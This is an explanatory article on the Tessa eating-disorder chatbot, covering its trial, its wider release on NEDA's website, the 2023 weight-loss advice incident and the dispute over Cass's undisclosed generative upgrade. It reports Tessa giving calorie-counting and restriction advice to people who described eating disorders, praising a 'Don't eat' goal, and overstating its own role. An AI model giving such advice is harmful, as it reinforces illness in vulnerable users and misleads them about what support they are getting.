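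Fitzsimmons-Craft was modest about what a chatbot could do. In September 2020, she told Wired that technology for eating disorders was "here to stay" but would not replace all human-led treatment, according to a later Wired article that the Houston Herald reprinted. In January 2022, IANS's *Now a chatbot to help reduce eating disorders* quoted her saying the chatbot offered "some aspects of moderation in an automated format".

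In February 2022, Taylor, who had been surprised by Tessa's effect, told The Hospitalist, "I think we succeeded very well." Fitzsimmons-Craft was just as enthusiastic about how quickly Tessa was moving to NEDA's website. In the same article, Attia expected a stronger trial, but Tessa moved so quickly that it reached the public before anyone could run one.

By May 2023, NEDA was closing its helpline, and journalists wanted to know whether Tessa could replace it. Fitzsimmons-Craft told NPR that Tessa was not an open-ended tool or a "listening ear, maybe like the helpline was". It taught strategies for dealing with disordered eating and body image. Fortune (2023) printed the "listening ear" remark on May 26, a few days before the diet advice became public, so she did not invent this description afterward to defend herself.

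In the same NPR story, which WHYY carried, she said that Tessa "can't go off the rails, so to speak". She probably did not know that Cass had added generative AI the year before.

After the withdrawal, Fitzsimmons-Craft said she was surprised and saddened by Tessa's advice. She told The New York Times, in *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023), that Tessa was "never designed as a one-to-one replacement for the helpline" and that it worked as prevention for people at high risk. In *Eating disorder helpline takes down chatbot after it gave weight loss advice* (Wells, 2023), broadcast in June, she said, "By design, it couldn't go off the rails." She explained that the team had written every reply in advance because they knew that "AI isn't ready for this population".

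### Who could use Tessa

NIMH's *Chatbot Encourages People With Eating Disorders to Seek Care* describes a separate chatbot, Alex, which the team built for people who already had an eating disorder. The 2022 plan was to offer Tessa to such people as well, even though the trial had excluded them. NEDA was not solely responsible for this mismatch, because Fitzsimmons-Craft announced the plan herself and said her group was working with X2AI to carry it out.

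Offering Tessa more widely was reasonable in some ways, since most people with eating disorders get no treatment and some of them might benefit from a short course on body image. But a reply that is only clumsy when sent to a woman who worries about her weight can be dangerous to someone who is starving herself. When Fitzsimmons-Craft announced the plan, she cited no evidence that the trial's results would apply to people who were already ill.

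In practice, NEDA seems to have let anyone use Tessa. The New York Times quotes a 2022 Instagram post in which NEDA invited people to chat with "a wellness chatbot" that would introduce "coping skills at your convenience". Several journalists and critics opened a chat in 2023, and none mentions having to complete a screening questionnaire.

The public version also described itself more broadly than the researchers did. It told a Motherboard reporter that it was a "mental health support chatbot". Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* reports that when Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in recovery from an eating disorder, asked what it did, it replied that its role was to support "individuals who are struggling with eating disorders". That reply contradicts the program's purpose, so the generative feature may have composed it.

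| | Version in the trial | Version on NEDA's website |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Women who screened as high risk | Apparently anyone who opened the chat |
| People with eating disorders | The team screened them out | Part of the planned audience |
| Replies | Prewritten | Prewritten, plus a generative feature that Cass added in 2022 |
| Evidence of benefit | A randomized trial with 700 women | NEDA reported good outcomes but gave no figures |

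It is unclear how many people used the public version, or how many of them had eating disorders. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, gave the total as 5,289 in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), but as "more than 2,500" in Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*. The lower figure is close to the 2,409 people in the transcript study, so she may have confused the two groups.

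### The helpline and the withdrawal

NEDA had run its helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. On March 31, 2023, four days after the staff gave formal notice of their vote to unionize, NEDA told them it would close the helpline. NEDA denied that the union was the reason. Its managers cited a rise in crisis messages, greater legal liability and waits of 6 to 11 days for a reply.

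NEDA's own statements had encouraged the belief that Tessa was replacing the helpline, though Thompson later called this "simply not true" and blamed the confusion on "conflated reporting". In a recording that NPR obtained, the board chair told staff that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa", which NEDA expected around June 1. An e-mail to volunteers called Tessa a "moderated, fully automated resource". Chan and colleagues had used "moderated" to describe guidance given by the chatbot itself, but many readers would assume that a person was watching the conversations.

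The news prompted people to try Tessa. Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer, got links unrelated to her questions. Maxwell asked for healthy-eating tips, and Tessa advised her to restrict certain foods, count calories, and weigh and measure herself regularly. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specializes in eating disorders, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and hated her body, and it gave her weight-loss advice too.

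Many doctors give similar advice to people without eating disorders, but it can reinforce the illness in someone who has one. Kendrin Sonneville, a public health researcher at the University of Michigan, told The New York Times that patients in treatment learn to trust their own sense of what to eat, whereas counting calories means following external rules. The advice also worked against Body Positive, in which users learned to notice hunger and fullness.

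When Maxwell posted about her conversation, NEDA vice president Sarah Chase accused her of promoting "a flat out lie". Gizmodo reported that Chase apologized after seeing the screenshots and then deleted her comments. On May 30, 2023, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

### How the diet advice got in

NEDA first suggested that people had manipulated the chatbot. Thompson told VentureBeat that Cass had seen a 600% surge in traffic and signs of "bad actors trying to trick Tessa". This explanation is weak because Maxwell and Conason asked ordinary questions, and a surge would be expected after national news coverage. Trickery might trigger the wrong prewritten reply, but it could not make a purely rule-based chatbot write a new one.

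Thompson also said that only 0.1% of Tessa's more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, had been off message. Michiel Rauws, the founder and chief executive of Cass, gave the same percentage. It is a poor measure of the risk, because most of those messages probably had nothing to do with dieting. A more useful figure would be how often Tessa gave dieting advice to people who asked about food or weight. Neither Thompson nor Rauws explained who had counted the bad replies or how.

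Rauws's explanation changed within days. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson reports that he was still trying to work out "how a closed system allowed this type of content". He then told NPR, in a story carried by WYSU as *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health* (2023), that Cass had made a "systems upgrade" in 2022, which included an "enhanced question and answer feature" built on generative AI.

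The second account is probably right. It fits the conversations, in which people asked questions and got detailed answers that were not part of Body Positive, and it was embarrassing for Cass to admit. After reading Maxwell's conversation, Fitzsimmons-Craft had independently suspected a bug or "a feature turned on that allowed some ChatGPT-like functionality", she told Scripps News in *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*.

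It is much harder to tell who approved the change. Rauws said it was part of Cass's contract with NEDA. Thompson replied that nobody had told NEDA about the changes, that it "would not have approved them", and that the arrangement allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming". Both could be sincere if the contract covered upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA realized that these would include generative AI. But this is a guess, since the news coverage does not quote the contract.

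Rauws also said that NEDA had told Cass earlier in 2023 about an unsuitable answer from the same feature. Thompson did not know which incident he meant, and Rauws declined to give details, citing a user's privacy. If Rauws is right, NEDA had a warning before May, though whoever reported the answer may not have known that software had composed it. Neither account suggests that the researchers knew about the upgrade.

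### The snack messages of October 2022

An earlier complaint had a different cause, according to Cass. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who directs the Multi-Service Eating Disorders Association in Massachusetts, took screenshots of Tessa telling her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. NEDA passed them on, and the wording quickly disappeared.

Ostroff saw the messages as "diet culture", the habit of treating foods as good or bad and restraint as a virtue. The messages were milder than the advice Maxwell received, but they weaken Thompson's later statement to VentureBeat that NEDA "hadn't seen anything like that" among Tessa's users.

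Rauws said that the snack messages were part of Tessa's "pre-scripted language, and not related to generative AI". Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written them. She told NPR that the advice was "not part of the rule-based program we originally designed".

These statements may both be true, because Tessa ran on the platform of X2AI, which had its own material on eating and weight from its older chatbot, Tess. Even during the research, users sometimes ended up outside Body Positive. Chan and colleagues describe someone who was partway through a passage on paid influencers when Tessa said it was confused, offered to start over and then asked, "What feeling would you like to focus on now?" That question looks like part of X2AI's general mental-health content. A similar routing fault could have produced the snack messages even if no one on the research team wrote them.

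The messages could also have come from Body Positive, since a line about snacks would fit its conversation on healthy eating. Chan and colleagues published only excerpts of the script, so readers cannot tell from their paper who wrote the messages. They probably could tell from the full script and a record of later edits.

### Whether Tessa could "go off the rails"

The snack dispute shows that Fitzsimmons-Craft's assurance depends on what "off the rails" means. If it means producing a sentence that nobody wrote, she was right about the version her team tested, which chose among prewritten replies and could not have composed a personal weight-loss plan. Thompson likewise called Tessa "a closed system" in Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023).

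But a member of the public would probably take the phrase to mean that Tessa could not say anything harmful, which was not true. Sixteen months earlier, the team had published the exchange in which Tessa praised a user whose eating goal was "Don't eat". That reply was dangerous even though it followed the script exactly. NPR recounted the exchange in the same May 2023 story as her assurance.

The assurance also depended on who controlled the software. The team had kept Tessa on its script partly by switching off functions of X2AI's platform, and a later change by the company could undo those settings. Chan and colleagues had recommended reading transcripts even after a program was final, but the news reports do not describe anyone doing this for the public version. The two complaints whose details are known came from outside experts who had tried Tessa.

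### Whether AI was ready

Fitzsimmons-Craft's statement that AI was not ready for this population is firmer than the 2022 paper. Chan and colleagues said they chose prewritten replies mainly because they lacked resources. They also had doubts about the technology and advised keeping a chatbot to its essential content "until natural language processing technology reaches maturity", but they discussed its limits mainly as a problem of misunderstood messages and frustrated users.

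The researchers also planned to train an AI-driven successor on Tessa's conversations. This plan is compatible with the 2023 statement, since AI that was not ready then might be ready later. Cass's upgrade was not the planned successor. The researchers did not build the upgrade, and neither Cass nor NEDA has described testing it with people at risk before its release.

In April 2025, Fitzsimmons-Craft was still using prewritten conversations for her new treatment chatbot. WashU gave a safety reason when it announced the project, citing a report in which ChatGPT-style programs produced harmful content about eating disorders 41% of the time. That figure is for older models, and the rate for current ones may be quite different.

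Later that year, she took a more favorable view of AI in *From Skepticism to Support*, a commentary with two colleagues (Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft, 2025) on a survey by Linardon and colleagues. The survey asked clinicians and members of the public about using AI in eating-disorder care, as Mitchison explains in another response, *AI-readiness in the eating disorders field*. Jacobson and colleagues argued that general-purpose AI often produces harmful content, but that "specialized, expert-developed AI interventions" can support people at risk. They wanted such tools to have strong guardrails and to complement human care rather than replace it.

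How much her view had changed since 2023 depends on what "specialized AI" means in the commentary. WashU's announcement calls her new rule-based chatbot an "artificial intelligence (AI) system", so the term could include chatbots like the original Tessa. If so, she had hardly changed her mind. If it means generative AI, she had gone from thinking generative AI wasn't ready to thinking that experts could make it safe enough.

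Knowing which evidence the commentary relies on would help to settle this, but its abstract refers only to "our recent empirical evidence". That may be the Tessa trial, though it was more than three years old by 2025. The 2025 trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot from Jacobson's group at Dartmouth, is more likely, and its participants included people at high risk of an eating disorder. If the evidence came from that trial, it concerns a different chatbot and doesn't support the feature that Cass added to Tessa.

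Tessa is an awkward example of the sensible distinction between specialized and general-purpose AI. *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025), a study of the risks of generative AI for people with eating disorders, recommends involving experts early in the design. Tessa's developers did that, and Psychiatric Times (2025) credited it with "the highest possible pedigree". Cass also specialized in mental-health chatbots. The expert-written program still gave diet advice because its operator could change the software after the experts had tested it.
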